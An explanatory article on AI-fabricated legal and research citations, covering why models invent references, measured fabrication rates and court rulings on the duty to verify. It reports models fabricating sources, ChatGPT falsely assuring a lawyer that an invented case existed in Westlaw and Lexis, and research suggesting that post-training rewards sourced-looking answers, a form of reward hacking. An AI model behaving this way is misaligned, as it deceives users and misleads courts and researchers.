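# Who must check AI output in law and research: fabricated citations and the duty to verify

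## What a citation promises and how AI breaks the promise

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court case, research paper or other source that does not exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points to one in a federal case in Puerto Rico in 2009, but they were rare until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and lawyers, litigants, scientists and consultants began to draft documents with language models. These programs generate text that sometimes includes fabricated citations, which people in the field call hallucinated citations. A related problem is the misrepresented source, a real case or paper cited for words or a claim it does not contain.

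Anyone who uses such a text in professional work without checking it against the sources passes on its errors. Courts, bar associations, journals and preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) have therefore had to decide who must check it, and they have reached different conclusions.

### What a citation is for

A citation lets a reader who does not trust the writer check a claim. Judges in common-law countries such as the United States and England decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so lawyers have to cite decisions that support their arguments, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to look them up. A lawyer who cites an invented decision is asking the court to apply law that does not exist.

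An American case citation identifies a court decision and where to find it. Liu and colleagues give the example "Aves v. Shah, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)". Aves and Shah are the parties. The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the cited passage is on page 767. The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993. Any of these details can be wrong even if the rest are right.

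Research papers use references to support claims that their authors did not establish themselves. A reader can check the earlier study to see how many patients it had, or whether it found the effect at all. Few readers look up every reference, but they trust a well-referenced page partly because they could. They extend the same trust to a fabricated reference, even though there is no study to check.

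### How a model produces a reference to nothing

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a probable next piece of text, given the text so far. Citations have a rigid form, and the model's training data contains many of them. The model can therefore fill in the form with likely parties, volume and court without looking anything up, whether or not the case exists.

That explains how an invented case can look right, but not why the model doesn't say it has no source. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) draws on Kalai and colleagues' explanation that training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance however small *p* is. If a wrong answer lost *c* points, guessing would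 score better only when *p* exceeded *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of four points, that means better than 80% confidence. In a court filing, a wrong authority can do far more harm than an admission of ignorance, but ordinary accuracy scores give both zero.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training makes fabrication worse. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions from law, science and medicine to twelve openly downloadable models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the raw text predictors and 56.7% after post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Asking for citations raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained models but not in the raw ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi suspects that evaluators reward answers that look well sourced, since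 a fake reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who does not open it. This explanation is unproven. Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would concentrate where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, but it did not, and a model that simply follows the instruction to cite something would behave in much the same way.

Search tools help because they give the model real records to cite. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system that retrieves papers from a research group's own document store. Its developers tested it on 100 items about papers missing from the store, most with invented identifiers, and it fabricated no references to the store with any of three underlying models.

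Commercial legal research tools that search a case-law database before answering still gave false or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries in a 2025 evaluation that Demir cites, though those products have changed since. The search can return the wrong case, the model can misdescribe the right one, or the right one may be missing from the results. Demir tested that last situation with 1,670 multiple-choice questions that left out the correct account of a cited case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six text-generating models chose a wrong account in 38% to 86% of the questions, with the lowest rate from Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current model, and the highest from GPT-4o-mini, an old one. All six are small or cheap models and ran with little or no reasoning, so larger ones may well do better.

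Even a search engine can produce a fabricated citation. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, a blog post by guestposter (2026), relays a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent, apparently taken from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

### Five errors and two checks

Liu and colleagues sorted the citation errors they found in American filings into five types.

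1. The source does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a 2025 case in Nevada, a self-represented litigant (a person who conducts a court case without a lawyer) cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". No such case exists.
2. The name and the number belong to different cases. A lawyer in *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* cited a Pennsylvania decision named *Tinch* under a database number that leads to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a New York case.
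3. The page is wrong. People make this slip without any help from AI: a brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, which predates ChatGPT, sent the reader to page 67 of a Supreme Court decision for something on page 68.
4. The quotation is altered or invented. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* put a sentence about the courts' power to punish bad-faith conduct in quotation marks and attributed it to *Chambers v. NASCO*. The sentence is not in that decision.
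5. The content is misstated. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* the defendant's lawyer wrote that a Pennsylvania court had stressed, in *Blackwell v. Eskin*, that a plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory words were and where they came from. *Blackwell* is a real case, and it contains no such discussion.

Two checks find these errors. An existence check confirms that the source exists and that its name, number and date match, which exposes invented cases and mismatched names. It can be quick. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a lookup tool in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions, that compares citations with more than 18 million on record. A support check means reading the source to confirm that it backs the claim. This is how to find wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated content, which pass an existence check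 because the case is real. Hicks also describes faults that even an accurate reading of the cited case can miss: a later court may have overturned the decision, or the argument may concede a point that the client did not need to give up.

The existence check has its own weakness, because a citation it fails to find may still be real. When Liu and colleagues ran 27,949 citations from appeal briefs of 2012 to 2021 through CourtListener, 2,854 had no match, mostly because they used the private numbering of the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports the results of checking the same AI-written legal texts against two snapshots of one national case registry, built ten weeks apart. The share of citations that looked fabricated was 15% to 21% with one snapshot and 0.1% to 1.1% with the other.

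A writer can also fix only the errors that would be caught by checking that a case exists or searching its text, and leave the others in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees in which the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations. He or she then filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

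Misstatement is now a large part of the problem. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, remarked that the problem often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law (Calvert, *A Ceaseless Struggle*, 2026). Demir took 2,203 court matters from a public database in October 2026, and 933 of them involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

### How many cases, and what the count leaves out

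Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, built that database and began collecting rulings in April 2025. Of the 2,203 matters, 1,264 dated from 2026, more than from all earlier years together. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But the quarterly count has fallen during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the unfinished fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem. The latest figures may rise as more rulings come to light, but the decline began before the latest quarter. That trend is hard to reconcile with the view of Liu and colleagues, writing earlier in the year, that such filings were growing steadily and the problem was not correcting itself.

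Charlotin's count includes a ruling, with a few exceptions, only where the court found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material. It leaves out mere accusations, fake citations that nobody noticed, and those a lawyer withdrew before the judge wrote about them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) likewise notes that every such tally includes only the people who got caught, and only when the court reported it.

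Counts of AI hallucination cases differ between sources, even for one country in one week. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database, while Lexis had put a warning label on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Charlotin's coverage is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. In Britain, the barrister Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October 2026, counting both suspected and confirmed ones.

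None of these totals is a rate. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, divides about 955 American cases by roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and gets about 0.002%. Clio warns that the true figure is almost certainly higher. The denominator is also too broad, because it includes every lawsuit in which nobody used AI. To calculate a useful rate, we would need to know how many filings were drafted with AI and how many of those contained a fabricated citation, caught or not, and Charlotin's count provides neither number.

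The same gap limits what we can learn from the database about who makes these errors. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less, but large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing, and those errors would leave no trace in court records. Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool, so the rulings are a poor guide to which models produce the errors.

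In science, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and found a sharp rise in non-existent ones.

### Fabrication rates across model generations

Measuring how often AI models fabricate citations requires testing the models directly. Liu and colleagues at Princeton did this as part of a larger project to build a benchmark for citation-checking software. They collected real filings that contained AI errors, reconstructed prompts that could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT. Each was the default free model of its time, which a self-represented litigant would most likely have used. The team looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if its name and number did not match. They did not count misstated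 content, so the results understate the errors.

| Model | Period | Fabricated citations | Chance of at least one in a document with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | late 2023 | about 25% | 94% |
| GPT-4o, best version | mid-2024 | 1.23% | 12% |
| GPT-5.1 | late 2025 | 6.57% | 49% |

The last column is calculated from the rates by treating each citation as independent of the others, which is not quite true of real documents. It still shows why even a single-digit rate should worry someone about to sign a brief. The newer models also put more citations into each document and cite a wider range of cases. The typical case that GPT-3.5 cited was a landmark that other decisions had cited more than 500 times, while for GPT-4o the figure fell as low as 105. Obscure cases take longer to verify, but they do not by themselves explain the rise in fabrication after 2024, since the GPT-4o models cited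 the widest range of cases and also had the lowest rate. The team's description of the test does not make clear whether the models could search the web, which could matter a good deal.

GPT-5.1 is now a year old, and OpenAI has moved on to its GPT-6 series. The most recent broad measurement comes from biomedicine. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models released up to May 2026 by removing one reference from each of 69 passages and asking the models to supply it without web search. The five models from 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer half the time. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time. Across all models, when a response identified a real paper, the author list was right only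 about half the time. When the list was wrong, the model had usually kept the true first author and invented the rest. The task was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages the missing reference was itself a fabrication in a published paper.

Results in law look even worse when models must work from memory. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models on recovering specific case citations without search, and the best scored below 7 out of 100.

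These numbers differ so much mainly because the tasks differ. A model drafting a brief can choose cases that appeared often in its training data, whereas Topaz and Chen each asked for a reference for a particular spot. None of these tests measures how often the largest models of late 2026 invent a source while drafting with search turned on, which is how many professionals now use them. Charlotin's belief that better models explain the falling count is plausible, but the published measurements do not yet confirm it.

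### Who could catch the error

Several people and institutions could stop a bad citation before anyone relies on it. The tool maker can connect the model to real records or train it to decline to answer. The drafter knows which sentences came from a machine. The signer, whose name makes them answerable for the filing or paper, can refuse to sign before checking it. A supervisor, such as the head of a law firm or laboratory, can require the check and make sure it happens. In court, the opponent also has a motive to look for bad citations. The gatekeeper, meaning the court, journal, conference or preprint server, then decides whether to accept the document. The reader is the last person who could catch the error.

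Citations get harder to check at each stage, because later checkers have less information and did not choose the sources. Liu and colleagues observe that when filers skip the check, it falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges, whom courts themselves regard as badly placed to do it. Lawyers caught skipping it have often pleaded lack of time. Self-represented litigants draft and sign their own filings without a supervisor, and a single query in a commercial legal database can cost up to $100. In Canada, however, one free database holds the judgments of all courts, and a tribunal there has remarked that checking a case takes only a simple search.

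An error that no one catches can enter the reference works that later checks depend on. In June 2023 a New York judge punished two lawyers for citing invented cases and attached one of the fake cases to the ruling, with a watermark warning against citing it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis then both loaded the full text of the fake decision, with working links from its citations to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it.

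## The lawyer who signs: from Mata v. Avianca to Fletcher v. Experian

The fake decision that Westlaw and Lexis briefly loaded in 2023 came from *Mata v. Avianca*, the first known case of lawyers accused of misusing ChatGPT. Judge Kevin Castel had no rule about AI to apply, but he did not need one because a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court already vouches for the law in it. He punished the lawyers for failing in that duty. Two federal appeals courts took the same approach in 2026, when the technology was no longer new.

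### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz's firm had limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT for some. According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz's requests included "show me more cases", and ChatGPT invented the cases it gave him.

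Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but did not look up any of the cases it cited. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca won extra time by falsely saying he was on vacation, then filed excerpts of the invented decisions that Schwartz had taken from ChatGPT. Schwartz had searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case was on Westlaw and Lexis. Almost three months after the original filing, the lawyers admitted what had happened.

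Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the two lawyers had come clean when Avianca's lawyers or the court first questioned the cases. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm. Lyon (2023) points out in *Fake Cases Real Consequences* that Castel punished them for using ChatGPT without adequate oversight, and would not have done so merely for using it.

### What the signature certifies

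Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers papers in federal trial courts. A lawyer or self-represented litigant who signs or files a paper, or later argues from it, certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief, formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

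An honest belief does not satisfy the rule unless an inquiry came first. LoDuca may well have believed the cases were real, but there was no evidence that he had asked Schwartz anything about the research. The rule does not list the steps that make an inquiry reasonable. The amount of work can vary with factors the drafting committee mentioned when it introduced the wording in 1983, such as how much time the signer had and whether he or she depended on another lawyer. The Supreme Court has said the rule aims to make lawyers stop, think and investigate before they file. An inquiry into a cited decision could hardly be reasonable if nobody opened the decision.

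Castel cited earlier rulings that a lawyer may get the law wrong, or make an argument that is unlikely to succeed, without deserving a sanction under the rule. That protection does not cover an invented decision, which is not existing law and gives no ground for changing the law. A misrepresented source can be harder to judge, because the court may have to decide whether the lawyer misread a real case or misstated it.

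The duty also continues after filing. Since 1993 the rule has covered "later advocating" a contention, so a lawyer who innocently cites a fake case but keeps defending it after an objection breaks the rule at that point. Any penalty must be no harsher than needed to deter the lawyer, and others in the same position, from similar conduct. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

### When a judge needs bad faith

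Carelessness is enough to break Rule 11, but whether a judge can punish it depends partly on who raises it. An opponent who wants a sanction must first serve the motion on the lawyer and wait 21 days, and a lawyer who withdraws the paper in that time avoids the sanction. If the lawyer does not withdraw it, the judge only has to find that the lawyer's inquiry was unreasonable. A judge who acts without a motion does not have to offer this grace period. For that reason, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes New York and Connecticut, held in 2003 that such a judge must find subjective bad faith, meaning that the lawyer acted dishonestly and not just carelessly. Other circuits have set different standards. Judges also have an inherent power to punish abuse of the court's process, but they usually must find bad faith to use it.

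Castel had raised the matter himself. He found bad faith mostly in what the lawyers did after the filing. They ignored signs that the cases were invented, which he called "conscious avoidance", and made false statements to the court.

The same New York court made no such finding in *United States v. Cohen* (2024), and imposed no sanction. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, wanted an early end to the court supervision that followed his prison sentence. He got three nonexistent cases from Google's chatbot Bard and passed them to his lawyer, who made the same mistake as LoDuca and signed the motion without reading the cases. The judge, Jesse Furman, considered this negligent but not dishonest. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such cases that unverified reliance creates a serious risk of punishment but does not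 automatically lead to it.

If a judge finds a fabricated citation that the opponent missed, the judge will be acting without a request, and in New York a careless but honest lawyer may then go unpunished. Gunder (2024), in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI*, describes the lawyers in the early cases as negligent and doubts that the rule is adequate. Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, proposes amending the rule.

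Lawyers may now find it harder to show that they were merely careless. Schwartz testified that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of super search engine, and few lawyers could credibly say that today. Law360's *Conn. Atty To Fork Over $3,500 For AI Errors* reports that a federal judge in Connecticut found subjective bad faith in a lawyer who had filed two motions full of AI errors, despite the lawyer's remorse and promise to check better. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a North Carolina judge found by clear and convincing evidence that a government lawyer, Rudy Renfer, had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations. Renfer had drafted the brief with AI and not verified it. The judge used the court's inherent power but issued only a public reprimand, because Renfer had already suffered professionally.

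### Fletcher v. Experian

Rule 46(c) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure lets appeals courts discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar" or for breaking a court rule, after notice and a chance to respond. Chief Judge Elrod of the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, relied on that rule and on the court's inherent power in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). Unbecoming conduct includes "egregious misjudgment" as well as deliberate deception, so an appeals court can discipline some careless lawyers whom a trial judge in New York might be unable to sanction.

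In the appeal, the firm challenged an order that it and its lawyer Shawn Jaffer pay about $33,000 of their opponents' legal fees. The trial judge had faulted Jaffer for suing over an alleged identity theft without even a minimal investigation. The Fifth Circuit set the order aside in January 2026, partly because Jaffer deserved a better chance to defend his investigation. By then the court had noticed problems in the reply brief, which only one lawyer, Heather Hersh, had signed.

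The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Hersh's brief attributed four of the quotations to one Supreme Court decision, *Fox v. Vice*, and one to the opponent's brief. Among the other misstatements, it said that an earlier Fifth Circuit decision had reversed a sanction which that decision had affirmed. It also denied that the lender Bridgecrest, one of the defendants, had ever served a formal Rule 11 motion. Bridgecrest had served the motion at least 21 days before filing it. An existence check would have caught few if any of these errors. Hersh needed to do a support check and, for the denial about the motion, to look at the record of her own case.

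In December 2025 the court ordered her to explain whether and how she had verified the brief. She answered that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. The judges did not believe her and sent more questions.

| What the court asked | What Hersh answered | What the court made of it |
|---|---|---|
| When did she learn of the errors? | When the court pointed them out | It had no reason to doubt this |
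| Which public versions had she used? | Google Scholar, CourtListener, Justia, FindLaw, Casetext and vLex | The first four were not a believable source of the quotations, and Casetext and vLex are generative AI products |
| Had she used AI, and how had she checked the citations? | She had used it to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs | It did not believe that this was all, and concluded that she had checked nothing |
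| Why were facts about the case itself wrong? | She did not explain how public sources could have caused this | Two misstatements of the record remained unexplained |
| How had case summaries led to false quotations? | She had taken paraphrases for the judges' own words | She did not identify one such summary, and the judges searched and found none |

The court concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief and probably part of her response to its order. It fined her $2,500.

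Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. An earlier Fifth Circuit decision suggests that an admonition may be enough for a lawyer who did not act intentionally or maliciously, had not offended before and had already apologized. But even if Hersh had been candid, this would not have been her first offence. The year before, a magistrate judge in Texas had found that she acted recklessly in another case. He did not fine her, but warned that similar conduct would probably bring a fine. Elrod also did not divide the $2,500 between the false brief and the evasive answers, so we cannot tell how much smaller the sanction would have been if Hersh had been honest.

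### How much checking is enough

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organization, publishes model ethics rules that states adapt and make binding. In July 2024, its ethics committee applied them to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The committee said that competence requires lawyers to understand what a tool can do and how it fails. They must protect client information they enter into it and sometimes tell clients they are using it. They must also be truthful to courts, supervise colleagues and staff who use AI, and bill fairly, which rules out charging clients for hours the tool saved.

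The committee wrote that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a program's contract summaries on a sample and found them accurate does not necessarily have to reread every contract. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general chatbot.

The appeals courts have been stricter. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit told lawyers who rely on AI to check the accuracy of every citation they present to the court. For court filings, the conflict is limited because the ABA committee also said that lawyers must review the analysis and citations in AI output and correct any errors before submitting it. The committee's graded standard matters mostly for work that isn't submitted to a court.

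It makes sense to treat filings differently because one false case can mislead a court, and testing a sample only gives an idea of how often a tool goes wrong. If a brief has 20 citations, one of them false, and the lawyer checks five at random, the chance of catching the false one is only 25%. Restrepo and colleagues worry that spot checks are even less reliable than that, because a lawyer may come to trust a model after several sound paragraphs and then miss what it fabricates. They base this on a highly simplified mathematical model and a simulated brief, so it remains a hypothesis about real systems, but the 25% figure is enough to rule out spot checks for citations.

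A drawback of the strict standard is that lawyers must spend as long on the support check when the tool is nearly always right as when it is often wrong, and a client may pay for that time. If legal tools improve a great deal, the case for a graded standard will get stronger. The courts have not yet said what error rate, if any, would lead them to accept one.

### When the tool is made for lawyers

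*Farris* tested the idea that lawyers can trust specialist AI tools more than general ones. A trial court had appointed Steven Howe to defend John Farris at public expense. Farris pleaded guilty, then appealed a finding that he had played a leading role in drug trafficking, which counted toward a longer sentence. Westlaw has an AI assistant called CoCounsel, and the judges became suspicious when they saw that the file name of Howe's main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

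All the authorities they questioned were real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them, and the brief misstated the outcome or reasoning of two Sixth Circuit decisions. It claimed the court had reversed a similar finding in *Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The court did set aside a longer sentence in *Anthony*, but over how to count the participants in the crime, an issue unrelated to Farris's appeal. The defendant there had conceded that he directed others.

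Howe explained that a staff member had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and he did the same with the reply brief. He had not used the program for an appeal before. He admitted that he had failed to verify the result and took full responsibility.

The Sixth Circuit gave Howe no credit for using a legal product from a well-known company or for spending hours revising its draft, though both might have earned him some leniency under the ABA's graded standard. The court wrote that lawyers must know how a technology can go wrong even when a trusted legal vendor provides it, and cited the research that found errors in such products. It also faulted him for leaving staff to supervise the AI's work when he was the lawyer responsible for the case.

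A New York case raises the same issue. *Mercante v. Tarzia* is a libel and slander suit before Judge Margo Brodie, according to the docket service PacerMonitor. Demir reports that in an order of October 2, 2026, the court considered papers whose author admitted taking points from Westlaw's AI without confirming them. Demir does not give the outcome, so the case is better evidence of how people use these tools than of how judges punish that use. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *The Growing Misuse of Gen AI in Federal Court* also found Lexis+ AI and CoCounsel among the tools involved in an early count of 147 federal cases, though less often than general chatbots.

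*Farris* also complicates Elrod's promise that candid lawyers fare better. The Sixth Circuit thanked Howe for his honesty and noted that he had no disciplinary record in 40 years. It did not fine him, but it removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. He may well have lost more than Hersh's $2,500. The two cases are not directly comparable, though, because the judges gave weight to the fact that Howe's client could not afford a lawyer and now had to wait for new briefs.

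The consequences can be much milder elsewhere. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to take a course on generative AI and set up clear procedures at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). The law firm Kegler Brown compared *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, a Seventh Circuit decision from the same spring, and concluded that courts agree lawyers must verify AI-generated work but disagree on how harshly to treat those who don't.

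### The case for holding the signer responsible

The main advantage of making the signer responsible is that everyone knows whom to ask. The Fifth Circuit sent its questions to Hersh because she alone had signed the brief. It never established which product generated the fabricated quotations, and it did not have to. Most of the American rulings Pfefferkorn studied do not identify the AI tool, so if the duty depended on the tool, many cases would stall on a technical question that the court had no good way to answer.

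Courts can also apply the existing rules immediately, and lawyers already know them. Elrod wrote that those rules are well equipped for AI cases, and her court had earlier dropped a proposed certificate rule for the same reason. A rule about generative AI would have to define the term, and somebody would argue that a particular research tool fell outside the definition. The signer's duty avoids that dispute because it doesn't depend on the tool. It applied both to LoDuca, who trusted a colleague, and to Howe, who trusted CoCounsel.

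Holding the signer responsible also puts the burden on someone who can act before the error does harm. The signer can read the cases, or refuse to sign until someone else has.

### The case against

A lawyer who signs a brief with a false citation is fined only if somebody catches the error, so skipping the check can save more than it risks. Suppose checking a brief takes $1,200 worth of a lawyer's time. If an unchecked draft has a 50% chance of containing a false citation, and a court punishes one such draft in four, then a $2,500 fine costs the lawyer about $310 per unchecked brief on average. The numbers other than the fine are only illustrative, and the calculation leaves out lost clients, bar discipline and embarrassing headlines. It doesn't show whether fines deter lawyers in practice, but when the fine is small, checking is worthwhile on financial grounds alone only if the chance of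 detection is high.

The signer may also know less than anyone else about where the text came from. LoDuca took no part in the research and did not know that ChatGPT had done it. Signing the filing made him responsible for it but did not alert him to the problem. Punishing lawyers in his position afterwards works only if they expect errors and look for them.

Fake citations have usually harmed other people by the time a judge identifies the signer. Castel listed some of the harms: the opponent spends money exposing the fake cases, the court loses time, and the client may lose the benefit of real arguments. A fine does not necessarily compensate any of these people. Hersh's $2,500 went to the court, and the order gave her opponents nothing. Farris did nothing wrong in his appeal, but he had to start again with a new lawyer.

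A client can even lose the case because of a lawyer's false citations. Steven Feldman filed them on three separate occasions while defending a company called Affable Avenue in a trademark case. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla in New York decided that only ending the case would be enough, and entered judgment against the company.

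## Supervisors, co-signers and heads of firms: the Ayinde judgment

One person may research the law for a court document, another may draft the argument, a supervisor may approve it, and two or more lawyers may put their names to it. In June 2025 two English judges ruled on what lawyers owe the court when someone else did the research. They also placed a duty on the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers, where self-employed barristers share offices and staff.

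In *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court of Justice heard two unrelated cases together under the Hamid jurisdiction, its power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to the court. The judges were Dame Victoria Sharp, President of the King's Bench Division, and Mr Justice Johnson.

### The pupil barrister and the law centre

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. When the council did not, he took it to court. His solicitor was Victor Amadigwe, chief executive of the charity Haringey Law Centre, who worked on the case with a paralegal. They hired Sarah Forey to draft the claim. She was a pupil barrister, still in the training period that begins a barrister's career.

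Forey's document cited five cases that did not exist. One, *El Gendi v Camden*, carried the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to house someone awaiting a review, but the Act provides only that the council "may" do so.

In February 2025 the council's solicitor told the law centre that he could not find the cases. Amadigwe and the paralegal asked Forey for copies, which she never sent. After a second letter stated that the cases did not exist, Forey drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors" and declining to explain it. She asked for someone to review her draft. Amadigwe told the paralegal to change "I" to "we" and send it.

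The council asked to recover its wasted costs, and Mr Justice Ritchie ordered Forey and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. Forey told him that she had copied *El Gendi* from her own list of cases, but he did not believe her. Nobody could check the list, because she had deleted it on the advice of a senior colleague. She denied using AI for legal research but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realizing what they were.

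The law centre did not normally check barristers' citations. Amadigwe said it had not occurred to him that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist. Forey said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her pupillage. Her chambers disputed that it had supervised her poorly.

The High Court cleared the paralegal, who had passed everything on and followed instructions. It referred Amadigwe to the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The two main questions were how he had responded to the council's letters and how he had satisfied himself that Forey was competent to do the work. Neither was about why he hadn't looked up the cases before filing, although Ritchie had said the solicitors shared responsibility for getting the document right. The court also asked the barristers' regulator to examine whether Forey's supervisors had done their job.

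### The solicitor who relied on his client

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun claimed £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and another company over a financing agreement. He did legal research himself, using AI tools, legal search engines and other websites. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on this research in a witness statement without checking it.

A court assistant listed 45 citations in their papers and found that 18 of the cases did not exist. Many of the real ones lacked the quoted words or had nothing to do with the application. One fake decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge dealing with the case. The High Court took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the citations were fake, since trying to fool Dias about her own decision was bound to fail.

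The court accepted that Al-Haroun had not meant to mislead anyone, but it did not excuse Hussain. It said it was extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research, and it referred Hussain and his firm to their regulator.

A barrister had also seen the papers. He advised against making the application but did not point out that the citations were fake. The court declined to refer him because he had not put the material before a judge, and it thought it was arguable whether he should have commented on the citations. So a lawyer who reads a document for another purpose does not necessarily take on the duty to check it.

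### What the court required of lawyers and their leaders

Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before relying on them in professional work, including advice to clients. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, which the judges compared to relying on the work of a trainee solicitor or a pupil barrister. Under that comparison, not knowing that a colleague had used AI is no excuse, because a trainee's work needs checking however it was produced.

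The judges also said that leaders of the profession, such as heads of chambers and managing partners, and regulators must take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone who provides legal services understands and meets their duties when using AI. The profession should expect questions at future Hamid hearings about whether its leaders have done this.

The judges reviewed professional guidance going back to 2023 and concluded that issuing guidance was not enough by itself. A managing partner could learn from the judgment that a court might ask about the firm's measures, but the judges did not list the measures that would be enough. They sent the judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, and asked them to consider urgently what to do next.

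### The court's powers and the state of mind each requires

The High Court of Justice set out the responses open to a judge, which range from public criticism to a criminal investigation.

| Response | State of mind required | Other conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonishment | None specified | Rarely enough by itself |
| Wasted costs order, which makes the lawyer pay | Negligence is enough | The conduct must have caused a party unnecessary costs, and the order must be just |
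| Striking out the case | None specified | A judge did this in May 2025 to a former solicitor who had cited 25 nonexistent cases |
| Referral to a regulator | None specified | Likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court |
| Contempt proceedings | Knowledge that the material is false, or no honest belief that it is true | Up to two years in prison |
| Referral to the police | Reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as deliberately using false material to interfere with justice | Up to life in prison for perverting the course of justice |

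A judge can also make an ordinary costs order. When choosing a response, judges consider factors such as how the false material reached the court, what it cost the other side and whether the lawyer explained it promptly and truthfully.

The careless but honest lawyer who might escape punishment in New York is likely to face a regulator in England.

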